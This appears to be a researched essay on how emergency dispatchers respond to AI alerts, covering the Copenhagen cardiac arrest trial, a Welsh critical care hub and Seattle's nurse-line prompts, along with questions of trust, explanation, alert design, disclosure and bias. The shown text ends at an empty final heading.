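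Manzey and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments. In one, by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct, but slowly when only 25% were. In another, by Bustamante, 18% of alarms were correct, the same share as in the Copenhagen trial, and participants separated true alarms from false ones better when they had information to check them against.

Findings from students in a laboratory do not always hold for professionals at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to study 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Forty-seven percent were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. They often acted before the alert appeared.

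Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated a higher share of nuisance alerts, at 62% for the same type of warning and 91% for low-altitude warnings. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the figures cannot show whether controllers ignored alerts that mattered.

Like the controllers, dispatchers are trained and have their own evidence to weigh against an alert. But 82% of the Copenhagen alerts were false, and dispatchers check an alert by questioning a frightened caller, which is harder than looking at a radar screen.

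Accounts also differ on how much checking the protocol involved. Blomberg and colleagues report that dispatchers who heeded an alert were to send an ambulance and a physician at once, while Zicari and colleagues report that they were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. If dispatchers usually asked again, the laboratory results suggest that they would have dismissed few alerts outright.

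### Forty alerts in sixteen months

Zicari and colleagues put the number of dispatchers at about 65. The table divides the trial's alerts evenly among them to estimate what each one experienced during the trial.

| Alerts shown during the trial | Whole centre | Average dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,581 | 40 |
| False | 2,122 | 33 |
| Excluded for other reasons | 141 | 2 |
| Confirmed arrests in the analysis | 318 | 5 |
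| Of these, arrests the dispatcher never recognised | 22 | 0.3 |

An average dispatcher saw an alert about every 12 days. Zicari and colleagues raise the possibility of alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after many have been false or useless. Alerts this infrequent would hardly have overwhelmed dispatchers, but dispatchers could still have learned to expect false ones. They would not have learned otherwise during the pilot month, since at the trial's rate each dispatcher would have seen five or six alerts, and only about one would have been correct.

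The correct alerts would also have done little to build trust. Dispatchers recognised the arrest in nearly all of those calls, often with no obvious help from the software. Only about one dispatcher in three would have had a call where the alert was right and they never recognised the arrest. Even then, they might not have found out, because ambulance crews had no structured way to report back, according to the assessors. A dispatcher who dismissed a correct alert could easily have remembered it as another false one.

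Low trust would therefore have been fairly well calibrated. Dispatchers who still doubted an alert after questioning the caller were nearly always right, so a campaign to increase trust in the same alerts could have made staff trust them too much. Feedback after each alert would be more useful because it would show dispatchers the few cases in which the model had detected something they had missed, and it would lower their trust if such cases were rarer than they thought.

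### Were the alerts rejected?

If low trust explains the trial's result, dispatchers must have seen alerts they needed and dismissed them. Zicari and colleagues left testing their hypotheses to a later stage of the assessment, but they already state in their recommendations that the trial "showed an important lack of trust". *To explain or not to explain* calls low trust a possible cause, but also says that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts. Neither claim follows from the trial's results, because the trial did not measure trust and dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert.

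In the 2025 analysis *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Elisabeth Hildt, who had taken part in the assessment, considers low trust, poor communication and limited training plausible reasons why dispatchers apparently did not comply, but stresses that no empirical study has investigated the question.

The Copenhagen results allow a rough test of whether dispatchers responded to alerts as students did in the alarm experiments. If dispatchers had matched their responses to the alerts' accuracy, they would have acted on 18% of the alerts for arrests they would otherwise have missed. Recognition would then have risen by 1.7 percentage points (18% of the 9.5 points available). It rose by 2.6 points, which is close, but the estimate is so uncertain that dispatchers could have acted on none of these alerts or on most of them.

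Other explanations also fit, because the published counts don't show whether an alert was rejected, redundant, unnoticed or followed by a misleading answer from the caller. The trial's logs of which alerts dispatchers heeded could help to tell these apart. If false alarms reduced their trust, dispatchers should have heeded fewer alerts as the months passed, and fewer still after a run of false ones. If they simply didn't notice some alerts, they should have heeded fewer while busy typing or talking, whatever their past experience. Interviews soon after the 22 missed arrests would have been even more informative.

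General surveys are a weak substitute for observing how dispatchers respond to alerts. The priorities in Carey's survey of US emergency communications professionals suggest some caution about advice during emergencies, but what people prioritise when buying software doesn't show how they would treat an alert in the middle of a call. The evidence from Uppsala is a better guide to behaviour, and staff there were quite willing to follow a model.

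### Would explanations help?

The Copenhagen alert gave neither a reason nor a level of confidence. *To explain or not to explain* proposes highlighting the words that most influenced the alert, using a method such as LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate how a complex one behaves on inputs close to a single case. A dispatcher might then notice a remark they had dismissed, or see that the alert was based on something irrelevant.

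Explaining an alert may bring little benefit in a typical call. The trial's leaders told the assessors that the model's estimate rises when the caller says the patient is unconscious, and that the alert appears if the caller then mentions blue lips. An explanation that highlighted those words would only repeat what the dispatcher had just heard. It is more likely to help when the dispatcher has misheard the caller or forgotten an earlier remark.

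In the protocol described in *To explain or not to explain*, a dispatcher who gets an alert asks the caller again about consciousness and breathing. The new answer gives the dispatcher evidence about the patient, rather than mainly about the model as an explanation would. The paper overlooks this check when it argues that a dispatcher without an explanation can only obey the software or refuse, and that the software therefore does not really support the decision.

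Explanations can also mislead. LIME's simpler model may not match the model it explains. Hildt describes a study in which three similar models for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans were each more than 82% accurate, but LIME pointed to some different brain regions for each. Even a faithful explanation takes time to read. *To explain or not to explain* cites experiments in which explanations did not necessarily make people follow a model more often, and in which users found a transparent model's errors harder to spot, possibly because they had too much information.

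Whether people agree with the model more often is the wrong measure anyway. Suppose dispatchers receive 290 new alerts, meaning alerts in calls where they have not already begun the response, and 10 are correct. In Copenhagen, about the same share of new alerts was correct, much lower than the 18% for all alerts. The response rates in this example are invented.

| | Correct alerts followed | False alerts followed | All alerts followed | Arrests found | Needless responses per arrest |
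|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2 | 28 |
| Persuasive explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% | 6 | 28 |
| Informative explanation | 60% | 20% | 21% | 6 | 9 |

The persuasive explanation triples how often dispatchers follow alerts but doesn't help them tell good alerts from bad. With the informative explanation, they find just as many cardiac arrests and make a third as many needless responses, but a study that measured only compliance would show almost no effect. Region Zealand's plan to show dispatchers the words behind each stroke assessment could have either effect, so its evaluation needs to count the false alerts that staff reject as well as the correct ones they follow.

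A system can also warn its users when not to rely on its model. Hildt describes a tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults that combines a model trained on patient data with rules based on expert knowledge. If the model and the rules give different results, or the case is too complex under the rules, the tool gives no diagnosis and refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist. Dispatchers cannot refer a cardiac arrest to someone else and wait, but if a notice showed that the model had recognized little of the caller's speech, they would know to disregard the lack of an alert. They could use that notice without knowing how the model works.

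## What dispatchers are doing when an alert appears

Alerts reach dispatchers who are already busy, which may be one reason why alerts change so little. Researchers have described dispatchers' work in some detail after sitting in dispatch rooms, interviewing dispatchers or listening to recorded calls. In the closest recent study, *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) examined a specialist team in Wales to find out where software might help before building any.

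### A critical care hub in Wales

The hub is a desk in the Welsh Ambulance Service's control centre in Cwmbran, staffed by a critical care clinician and an allocator. Call-takers elsewhere in the centre answer nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, and the ambulance service handles all of them in the usual way. The hub's staff search the same calls for patients who need an advanced team, which can bring intensive care to the scene by helicopter or car. They send a team to about 15 incidents a day, or roughly 0.75% of calls, which is close to the base rate of cardiac arrest in the Copenhagen trial.

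A researcher spent more than 50 hours at the hub and a similar amount of time in meetings and discussions, then recorded 22 hours of work in detail over three day shifts and two night shifts. Those records mostly cover what staff said and to whom, because under the ethics approval the observer had to stay too far away to read the screens. Three of the five authors work for the critical care service, so they know the job well but are not neutral about it.

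Staff usually make up to three decisions about a call:

| Decision | What staff have to go on | Calls that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Open the call? | One line in a list: location, age, a code and a few words | All |
| Find out more from the scene? | The call-taker's notes | Over half |
| Send an advanced team? | The live call or a conversation with someone at the scene, and where the teams are | Under 2% |

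At 1,000 calls a day, staff open a call about every minute and a half on average. The list holds around 100 calls at quiet times and 250 at busy ones, but fewer than 50 fit on a screen, and calls change position as updates come in. Each person also has at least four screens, a tablet, a telephone and a radio.

On average, the two spoke to each other or to someone outside the hub every two minutes. Most often they updated each other on the overall situation, such as which team would soon be free. In one busy hour, 20 of 24 such exchanges were updates nobody asked for. In another, with one of the same people on duty, only 4 of 29 were. Colleagues who work this closely can judge what the other needs to know and when to mention it, but an alert appears whether or not anyone can attend to it.

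### Running a call

The hub's staff can often just listen in, but a dispatcher who answers calls also has to run the conversation. In *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (2015), Alfsen, Møller and colleagues analysed 21 recorded calls to the Copenhagen centre and found that dispatchers often had to assess the patient while instructing and calming the caller. Dispatchers may also have to deal with more than one speaker, as call-handlers did in 53% of the Scottish calls that Farquharson and colleagues analysed.

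Dispatchers try to picture the scene from these fragments. For *Naturalistic Decision Making in Emergency Ambulance Command and Control*, Wong and Blandford (2001) conducted 13 interviews at the London Ambulance Service, where call-takers answered the phones and separate staff assigned the ambulances. The staff who assigned ambulances described building a mental picture from callers' conflicting accounts of the same incident. The interviews were about memorable, usually major incidents, so routine work may be simpler. For *Medical dispatchers' perception of the interaction with the caller during emergency calls*, Møller, Jensen and colleagues (2021) interviewed dispatchers in Copenhagen, who drew on years of work in ambulances and emergency departments to imagine what they could not see. Nurses and paramedics consulted each other when they were uncertain.

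Much of this knowledge never enters a computer. In London in 2001, staff kept paper tickets in a slotted metal box, and a ticket turned back to front meant the ambulance had finished its job. The Welsh staff still keep some information about hospital capacity and faulty equipment in their heads or on paper. Dispatchers also cover for one another. Those interviewed for *Stewarding scarce response capacity* watched the queue for a colleague who was busy with something urgent.

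A judgement formed this way can be hard to reverse. When a caller said the patient was breathing, the Copenhagen dispatchers tended to drop the cardiac arrest questions and move on to first aid or the patient's history. In some calls they continued until the ambulance arrived. They returned to the arrest questions if the caller reported the patient was getting worse. Alfsen and colleagues deliberately included 13 missed arrests among their 21 calls, so the sample can show how dispatchers miss an arrest but not how often they miss one this way.

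The Welsh staff change their minds more easily than a dispatcher in the middle of a call. Their list marks calls with new information, they expect to return to some they had passed over, and reconsidering one may take only a click. A dispatcher on a call may have to stop giving first aid advice and persuade a caller who has just said "he's breathing" to start chest compressions. An alert that comes after the dispatcher has started giving that advice therefore needs to be more convincing than one that comes before.

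### Where the Welsh staff want help

The hub's staff wanted software to help only with the first decision, whether to open a call. Wilson and colleagues plan to show them a simple score in the existing list, partly because the information for this decision is already in one system and clinicians could quickly review a few calls per shift in which they and the software disagreed. A wrong suggestion would waste little more than the time it takes to read some notes.

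Staff thought software would be much less useful for the later decisions. They would want to check what it had picked up and where, and one pointed out that a colleague could explain a judgement in a few words. They expected explanations from software to be long and hard to question. They also doubted that it could follow up on what it picked up during a call. For example, a clinician who hears a baby crying during a call about a choking child immediately asks whether that is the patient.

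Software for the final decision would also be difficult to train. Records show whether an advanced team treated the patient, but not whether sending the team was right. A patient who needed the team may die before it can do anything, or may need only close monitoring on the way to hospital.

The hub has already tried a version of the first-step idea without AI. Call-takers could flag calls in the list that they thought would interest the hub, but they flagged many that did not need an advanced team and missed many that did. Although the flags were in the right place, they were wrong so often that checking them became an extra task with no perceived benefit, and the service removed them.

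A model might not do better, because it would work from one line of text, while the call-takers had heard the whole call. But most call-takers have no clinical training, and the model could learn from the judgements of the hub's clinicians. A score could be most useful when both staff have been busy with other work. They may not have looked at the list for anything from a few minutes to over half an hour, so a high score could point them to a call they have not yet seen. That would be new information, unlike most of the correct alerts in Copenhagen.

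The study records what staff want and why, but does not test whether a score improves their decisions. People can be wrong about what would help them, particularly when they have to imagine the software. Staff objected to getting help with the later decisions partly because of wordy explanations and clumsy screens, which better software might avoid.

### When in the call to show an alert

An early alert can reach the dispatcher before they have made up their mind, but it is based on only a few words of the call. A later alert is based on more evidence, but by then the dispatcher may have settled on another explanation. The Copenhagen alert could appear at any moment, even while the caller was answering a question or the dispatcher was giving an instruction. Delaying it until a pause would make it easier to take in but would use up some of its 20-second lead.

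The recorded calls suggest that a good moment for an alert would be just after the caller says that an unconscious patient is breathing, before the dispatcher moves on. But the same answer can also mislead a model that relies on words. A fixed reminder to check the breathing again would not depend on the model's estimate. The Danish service that added pop-up reminders recognised more cardiac arrests afterwards, but it also trained its dispatchers, so the reminders may not account for all of the improvement.

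No experiment seems to have compared the same alert at different moments in an emergency call, and the Uppsala trial did not vary when its rankings appeared.

### Passive display or interruption

Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) proposed in *Unremarkable AI* that advice should fit unobtrusively into people's routines. They worked with hospital teams that decide whether to implant a mechanical pump in patients with severe heart failure. The senior doctors considered most cases straightforward and seldom made these decisions at a computer, so they were unlikely to open a separate tool. The researchers designed software that prepares the slides for the team's regular meeting and puts a small survival chart in the top right corner.

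The doctors can pass over the chart when it matches their judgment, but when it doesn't, everyone in the room can see the conflict, and a nurse can point to the chart instead of openly contradicting a surgeon. The advice should therefore slow only the decisions it might change.

Yang and colleagues presented the design in meetings at two US hospitals and interviewed 17 clinicians across three hospitals. None objected to having predictions in the meeting. The hospitals did not let the researchers use current patients' cases, and the invented cases led to long, awkward silences. The researchers could not tell whether the chart was noticeable enough to slow a questionable decision.

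However, people may overlook unobtrusive advice when they need it, and a randomised trial in US neurology clinics suggests this is a serious problem. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues used a model to identify patients at raised risk of a suicide attempt. In half of 596 visits, the clinician got a pop-up as well as a note in the patient's summary panel. In the other half, the clinician got only the note, which showed the same message if they moved the cursor over it. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those without it.

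The pop-ups probably had a smaller effect on whether clinicians assessed patients than on whether they chose to. Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 121 visits after a pop-up, but only 63 of those visits had a written assessment, compared with 11 of the 12 such visits in the other group. Some clinicians may have clicked just to dismiss the message, or asked the patient without writing it down. The trial also could not show whether the pop-ups prevented harm, because Walsh and colleagues recorded no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group during the following month.

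The harm done by interrupting people depends on how often it happens. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues suggest in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (2019) that passive advice may cause less alert fatigue. Hospital staff in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted interruptions to reflect how critical the matter was and what else they were doing. These two criteria can conflict in a dispatch room, because a possible cardiac arrest and the conversation that the alert interrupts are both highly critical.

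For a rare, urgent condition, an alert that interrupts seems better. A note that a neurologist overlooks at the start of a visit may still be useful ten minutes later, but most patients in cardiac arrest are beyond help after ten minutes. The unobtrusive heart-pump chart also relied on someone in a full room who might speak up, while a dispatcher often sees an alert alone. A quiet score suits the Welsh hub better because staff keep returning to the list.

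A more visible alert probably would not have changed the Copenhagen result much, though. The alert was already conspicuous, and dispatchers seldom needed it to recognise an arrest. The neurology pop-up, by contrast, prompted suicide risk assessments, which clinicians had documented in only 8% of comparable visits the year before.

### A probability or a yes-or-no message

A yes-or-no message is quick to read, but it hides the model's confidence and fixes the threshold in advance. That would be awkward at the Welsh hub, where staff open more calls at quiet times than at busy ones. If calls were ranked by score, staff could work down the list as far as time allowed.

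Dispatchers who are given a number still have to interpret it. When Yang and colleagues showed clinicians the same survival estimate for the same invented patient, some concluded that the pump would be futile and others that the team should implant it at once. A dispatcher could likewise take "18%" to mean that the patient is probably not in cardiac arrest, or that the risk is too high to ignore. The service would have to say in advance what staff should do at that level.

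No trial in dispatch seems to have compared showing staff a probability with showing them a yes-or-no alert. The nearest evidence comes from Uppsala, where a marker's colour showed the model's confidence but made little difference to whether staff followed the marker. Displaying the model's confidence may therefore achieve little unless staff know how to use it.

### A question, a conclusion or an instruction

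An alert can suggest what is wrong, what to do or what to ask. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were instructed to call the police only if they thought the man in the summary might turn violent.

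Some participants saw an instruction from the model to call the police. Others saw a description saying that the model had flagged a risk of violence. For some in each group, the model was biased and suggested police more often if the man was Black or Muslim. The table shows how much the model's suggestion multiplied the odds that participants called the police, so 1 means no influence.

| | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Description, unbiased model | Description, biased model |
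|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Others | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Instructions strongly influenced participants whether or not the model was biased. Descriptions had much less influence, and their only clear effect was on clinicians who saw the unbiased model. Descriptions therefore protected people from bad advice but also weakened good advice. Participants read a written summary and had no frightened caller on the line, so working dispatchers might respond differently. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased model's flags because it recommended the police unreasonably often.

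The Copenhagen alert mixed the two forms: its text was a description, but the trial's protocol added an instruction to send help. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, argues that a recommendation presupposes value judgements, while a description leaves more of them to the person deciding. In Copenhagen, one such judgement was how many needless responses are acceptable for each arrest found. The paper adds that descriptions are not neutral either, and a threshold for showing alerts already reflects a view on how many needless responses are acceptable.

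A suggested question commits the dispatcher to less than an alert does. The Welsh staff who listen in on a colleague's call can already type a question that appears on the call-taker's screen, without interrupting the conversation. Software could do the same, but a question helps only if it gets a new answer. In one of the missed cardiac arrests in Copenhagen, the dispatcher asked the caller to check whether the patient's chest was moving, and the caller said it was. A better prompt might be a question about something the dispatcher had not yet covered, such as the colour of the patient's face, which earlier studies have linked to successful recognition.

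Researchers are developing similar help for other live conversations. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) proposes that software for research interviewers should aim to give help that is timely, relevant, readable at a glance and under the interviewer's control. These aims also make sense for dispatch, but no experiment seems to have compared suggested questions with suggested conclusions during emergency calls.

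### Whether to require a response

Dispatchers in Copenhagen could ignore an alert without giving a reason. If they had to accept or dismiss each one, the service could be more certain they had seen it. Asking for a reason would also help distinguish alerts they didn't believe from alerts that repeated what they already knew. But dispatchers would have to accept or dismiss the alert, and give any reason, in the middle of a call.

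*Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reports that clinicians treating sinus infections took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge a pop-up about antibiotics. The share of patients who got the best treatment rose from 7% before the alert was introduced to 30% afterward, although other changes could have contributed. At seven seconds per alert, an average Copenhagen dispatcher would have spent less than five minutes acknowledging alerts over the whole trial, but in a single cardiac arrest call, seven seconds is a third of the alert's typical lead.

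The written assessments in the neurology trial also show that a click is weak evidence of action. A dispatch service could avoid both problems by letting staff ignore the alert during the call and asking them why afterwards, while they still remember.

### When to stay silent

Hiding alerts once the dispatcher has acted would spare staff many interruptions. Blomberg and colleagues do not report whether their software did this. It is hard to decide, though, which actions should be enough to hide an alert. In 5 of the 13 missed arrests that Alfsen and colleagues analysed, the dispatcher had already sent both an ambulance and a physician but had not started CPR instructions. Software that stopped alerting once the vehicles were on their way would not have helped in those five calls.

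Hiding the alert only after CPR instructions have begun would be safer. Software that analyzes the call audio could in principle detect when they begin, although a mistake could hide an alert the dispatcher needs. Showing nothing after that point would also keep dispatchers from seeing the many cases in which the model's output matches their own judgment, which Yang and colleagues expected to build trust. A small mark could show these matches without interrupting anyone, and the conspicuous alert could be kept for calls in which nobody has started CPR.

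## Prompts in Seattle that changed where callers were sent

The Seattle Fire Department uses alerts, which it calls prompts, to suggest that dispatchers transfer some 911 callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. The prompts appear when Corti's software classifies a caller's problem as minor. The department reports that transfers rose by 32% after the prompts began. That looks like a much bigger effect than the cardiac arrest alerts had in Corti's Copenhagen trial, but Seattle had no control group, and the department had no figures on how callers fared.

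Much of what the public knows about the prompts comes from a Seattle Times investigation published in June, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

### From finished calls to live ones

In 2018, Corti began a research partnership with Seattle's emergency medical service, hoping to build on its work in Copenhagen. It first used Seattle calls to test whether its software could detect cardiac arrest. In 2019, Corti and the Fire Department signed an agreement that gave the company access to 911 calls to train an application meant to analyse voices, including intonation, and filter out background noise.

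Around the same time, the department rebuilt its call-taking process on custom Corti software. It wanted shorter, more uniform calls and protocols it could write itself, according to Corti's customer testimonial *Seattle's Emergency Services*. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that the department at first used Corti's AI only to review completed calls, mainly to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. Before that, staff could reliably review only 0.25% of calls, according to Corti's *Seattle Fire Dept Triaging Accuracy*. Corti reports 149,000 medical calls a year, so that is about one call a day.

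Accounts differ on when the AI began advising dispatchers during calls. Corti's chief executive has written that AI has provided "real-time, data-driven support" in cities like Seattle since 2019, but Lombard says it was first used live in December 2023. The chief executive may have been counting the call-taking software.

### The nurse line

The department began transferring callers to the nurse line in 2022. American Medical Response (AMR), which provides most of Seattle's basic ambulance transport, runs the line from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, connect callers to a virtual appointment, send them to a clinic by Uber, or order an ambulance. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that the department had a limited number of vehicles and that calls were rising rapidly, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026).

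That year, the department also changed AMR's contract. AMR generally faces penalties if its ambulances arrive late. According to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, the new terms exempted ambulances ordered by a nurse from both the time standards and the city's tracking. If a dispatcher transfers a caller to a nurse by mistake, the nurse can order an ambulance, but because of the exemption the patient may wait hours for it.

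Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 in 2022, and a dispatcher transferred her to the line. She then waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and called back several times. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she died without receiving care.

Hogan died before the live prompts began in December 2023, so they cannot have contributed to her death. Some accounts leave this timing unclear, including OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, which links the software to "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". Her case does show how long a transferred caller could wait under contract terms that still applied when the prompts began.

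### What changed after December 2023

The software now monitors all of the department's medical calls and messages the dispatcher when a call seems suitable for the nurse line. Scoggins told the council that the software responds to the caller's words, pace and tone. If so, it uses more of the sound than the Copenhagen model, which its developers limited to words.

The department has not published how it trained the model. In a March 2024 IWCE talk, *AI-Assisted 911 Call Diversion*, a Corti manager described training such models on a service's own procedures and past calls. A model trained on past transfers would partly repeat what dispatchers had done in similar calls, much as the Danish stroke model seems to have learned from call-takers' use of the word "ambulance". It might suggest transfers that dispatchers would consider normal, whether or not those transfers had been good for the patients.

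An August 2024 news release from Corti quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, as crediting the company's technology and prompts with "over 50 percent more referrals" to nurse lines. A department spokesperson told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase was actually 32%. A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

The department had wanted dispatchers to use the nurse line more consistently, because some transferred callers more often than others. In April 2025, Sayre spoke about the system at a Canadian symposium on cardiac arrest, in a session titled "Optimization of 9-1-1 Telecommunication" (CanSAVE, 2025). According to the symposium's report, which Beekman quotes, he said the department had not seen the consistency it had hoped for. But he also said it had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use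 it for more serious calls.

The inconsistency is a clue to how dispatchers used the prompts. Suppose two dispatchers each take 1,000 similar calls, and the software prompts a transfer in 130 of each dispatcher's calls, including every call the dispatcher would have transferred anyway. These figures are invented, except for the 32% increase.

| | Transfers before prompts | After, if both act on 20% of new prompts | After, if both transfer 32% more callers |
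|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher who seldom uses the nurse line | 20 | 42 | 26 |
| Dispatcher who often uses it | 80 | 90 | 106 |
| Total | 100 | 132 | 132 |
| Gap between the two | 60 | 48 | 80 |

A new prompt is one that appears during a call the dispatcher would not otherwise have transferred. The dispatcher who seldom uses the line gets 110 new prompts and the other gets 50, so the gap between them narrows if both act on the same share. In the last column, the gap widens because the dispatcher who seldom uses the line acts on about 5% of new prompts and the other acts on about half.

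If the prompts caused the increase in Seattle, dispatchers who already liked the nurse line were probably more willing to follow them. The software would then have reinforced existing habits more than it spread a common standard. Something else may instead have raised every dispatcher's transfers, and the prompts may have had little effect.

### Why dispatchers might have followed the prompts

Seattle's dispatchers had more room to change than Copenhagen's, who already recognised nine in ten of the cardiac arrests that the software flagged. Since some Seattle dispatchers transferred far fewer callers to the nurse line than others did, some were probably sending ambulances to callers whom a colleague would have transferred. In those calls, a prompt could work just by reminding the dispatcher that the nurse line was an option, even if it provided no new information about the patient.

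The suggested action was also easy, because a dispatcher with a minor case already has to choose between an ambulance and the nurse line, and the prompt suggests one of them. Staff in Uppsala who asked for a ranking were also about to make the decision it concerned, and they usually followed it. Dispatchers had to do much more in response to the Copenhagen alert, often while they were still trying to find out what was wrong.

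A transfer may also have felt safe because a nurse would speak to the caller next and could order an ambulance. This reassurance was partly false because the city did not limit or track how long these ambulances took.

Dispatchers and managers may also have shared an aim, since both have reason to keep ambulances free when calls are rising, and every transfer that ends without an ambulance helps. In a promotional video for Corti, the department's lead dispatcher, Hilton Almond, described working with the company as a daily effort to save more lives. The video is poor evidence of what dispatchers in general think, and neither the department nor Corti has published a survey of them.

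Department policy probably mattered too. The department had set up the nurse line, written the protocols for using it and explicitly aimed for more consistent use, so a dispatcher who followed a prompt was doing what management wanted. In Copenhagen, by contrast, a dispatcher who followed a false alert tied up a physician. But Seattle's policy could have raised transfers without any AI, through training or reminders from supervisors.

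Fear of punishment is a less likely explanation. Lombard told Beekman that the department does not penalise dispatchers who ignore prompts. Emily Brice of the non-profit Northwest Health Law Advocates considers this important, because an incentive to agree with the AI could erode human control. The freedom to ignore prompts may also help explain why dispatchers did not become more consistent. The department could make them more consistent by requiring a transfer after every prompt, but the software would then effectively be making the decision.

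A trial could separate these explanations. The software already analyses every call, so the department could hide the prompts from a random half of dispatchers and record when they would have appeared. The department could also give some dispatchers a fixed reminder about the nurse line on every minor call. If the reminder raised transfers as much as the prompts did, the model's analysis would be adding little.

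### What the 32% figure leaves out

The department has not said how many callers it transferred before the prompts, or which periods it compared. A 32% rise would mean about 480 more transfers a year if 1% of Seattle's 149,000 medical calls had been going to the nurse line, and about 4,800 more if 10% had.

Some of the increase would probably have happened without the prompts. Scoggins describes a rapidly rising call load, which could have increased transfers even if dispatchers worked as before. If calls grew by a hypothetical 10%, for example, the rise in transfers per call would be 20% (1.32 divided by 1.10). The nurse line was also less than two years old when the prompts started, so dispatchers may still have been getting used to it. Staff turnover, new training or a change in the mix of calls could also have contributed.

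The department also has not published how many prompts dispatchers saw or followed. Without those figures and a control group like Uppsala's, outsiders cannot estimate what share of the new prompts dispatchers acted on.

The most serious gap is that the number of transfers doesn't show whether they helped callers. A transfer spares someone who needs only advice a needless ambulance trip and perhaps a long wait in an emergency department. It harms someone who sounds calm but has a serious illness. Following a wrong prompt is therefore more dangerous than following a false alert in Copenhagen, where the mistake was to send too much help. A 32% rise in transfers could come from better judgement or from carelessness.

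Three sets of numbers would help to tell these apart:

- how many transferred callers the nurses sent an ambulance to, and how long it took
- how many called 911 again, went to hospital or died in the following days
- how these results differed between prompted and unprompted transfers

The share of transferred callers for whom nurses ordered an ambulance would show how much work the transfers saved. If that share were 40%, for example, 1,000 transfers would avoid at most 600 ambulance trips.

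Beekman reports that in May 2026 the department had no metrics to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said it was not clear whether the system was good or bad. Sayre's claim to have validated the system therefore seems premature. The known results are consistent with the prompts influencing dispatchers, but they include no evidence on whether the extra transfers were safe. The department would need much stronger evidence to include more serious calls, as Sayre wanted to do next.

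A newer data system might eventually provide some of it. The University of Washington Department of Emergency Medicine's *Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response* (2026) describes how the university and the city linked dispatch data to paramedics' patient records. But callers who get only telephone advice never meet a paramedic, so these callers, who matter most here, may be missing from those records. Adding AMR's nurse line records and hospital data would make the data more complete.

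### Disclosure and review

Seattle did not tell callers that AI was listening to them. The department confirmed this to Beekman in late May 2026, two months after the newspaper began asking. The department said the total annual cost was about $260,000 but could not provide a detailed account of its payments to Corti.

Some information about the technology was public. Corti had publicised the prompts in 2024, and in 2025 the department demonstrated Corti's technology to visitors from Dallas, Alaska, Taiwan and the Coast Guard. That September, Sundberg (2025) reported in *Harrell Pledges Seattle Will Be AI Leader, Plan Fuzzy on Details* that the city had included Corti in a list of AI pilots. However, the city described the work as audio analysis of non-emergency calls, along with triage, documentation and training, and listed it as completed. A resident who read the list would probably not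 have realised that the software was analysing every 911 medical call.

The city had not reviewed the software under its surveillance ordinance either, which covers technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer who directs a technology policy clinic at the University of Washington, could not see why the city had not reviewed it. 911 calls have long been recorded and partly public, but Hutson argued that AI adds complexity. The city had already applied the ordinance to a more conventional tool in the same dispatch room. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, a city auditor's report by Garcia and Jones (2022), examined the department's dispatch software, which recommends what type of vehicle to send based on the reported problem and location.

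Lombard replied that the department had been conservative in using AI on live calls, that dispatchers had "the ultimate authority" and that patients' confidential information was not at risk. A Corti spokesperson said trained dispatchers made every decision under the department's protocols. Corti uses Seattle's calls to train the department's AI, but says it does not own the data and is not allowed to use it to train models for other customers.

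These replies cover who makes the decision and who may use the data, but not whether callers should know about the software or whether it works equally well for all of them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued that someone wrongly sent out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. The city could not explain this without a record of whether a prompt appeared and how the dispatcher responded.

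In 2019, a city technology officer had already warned the department that using AI on 911 medical calls could worsen bias, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including planning to share details with the public, but her recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere".

The memo's concerns included accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer*. The concern about accents was well founded, since Corti's Copenhagen model did worse with heavy dialects, though the Seattle software may not have the same weakness. If it misses signs of danger in some callers' speech, it could direct those callers away from an ambulance more often. The department could check by comparing outcomes after prompted transfers across groups of callers.

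### The council hearing and what followed

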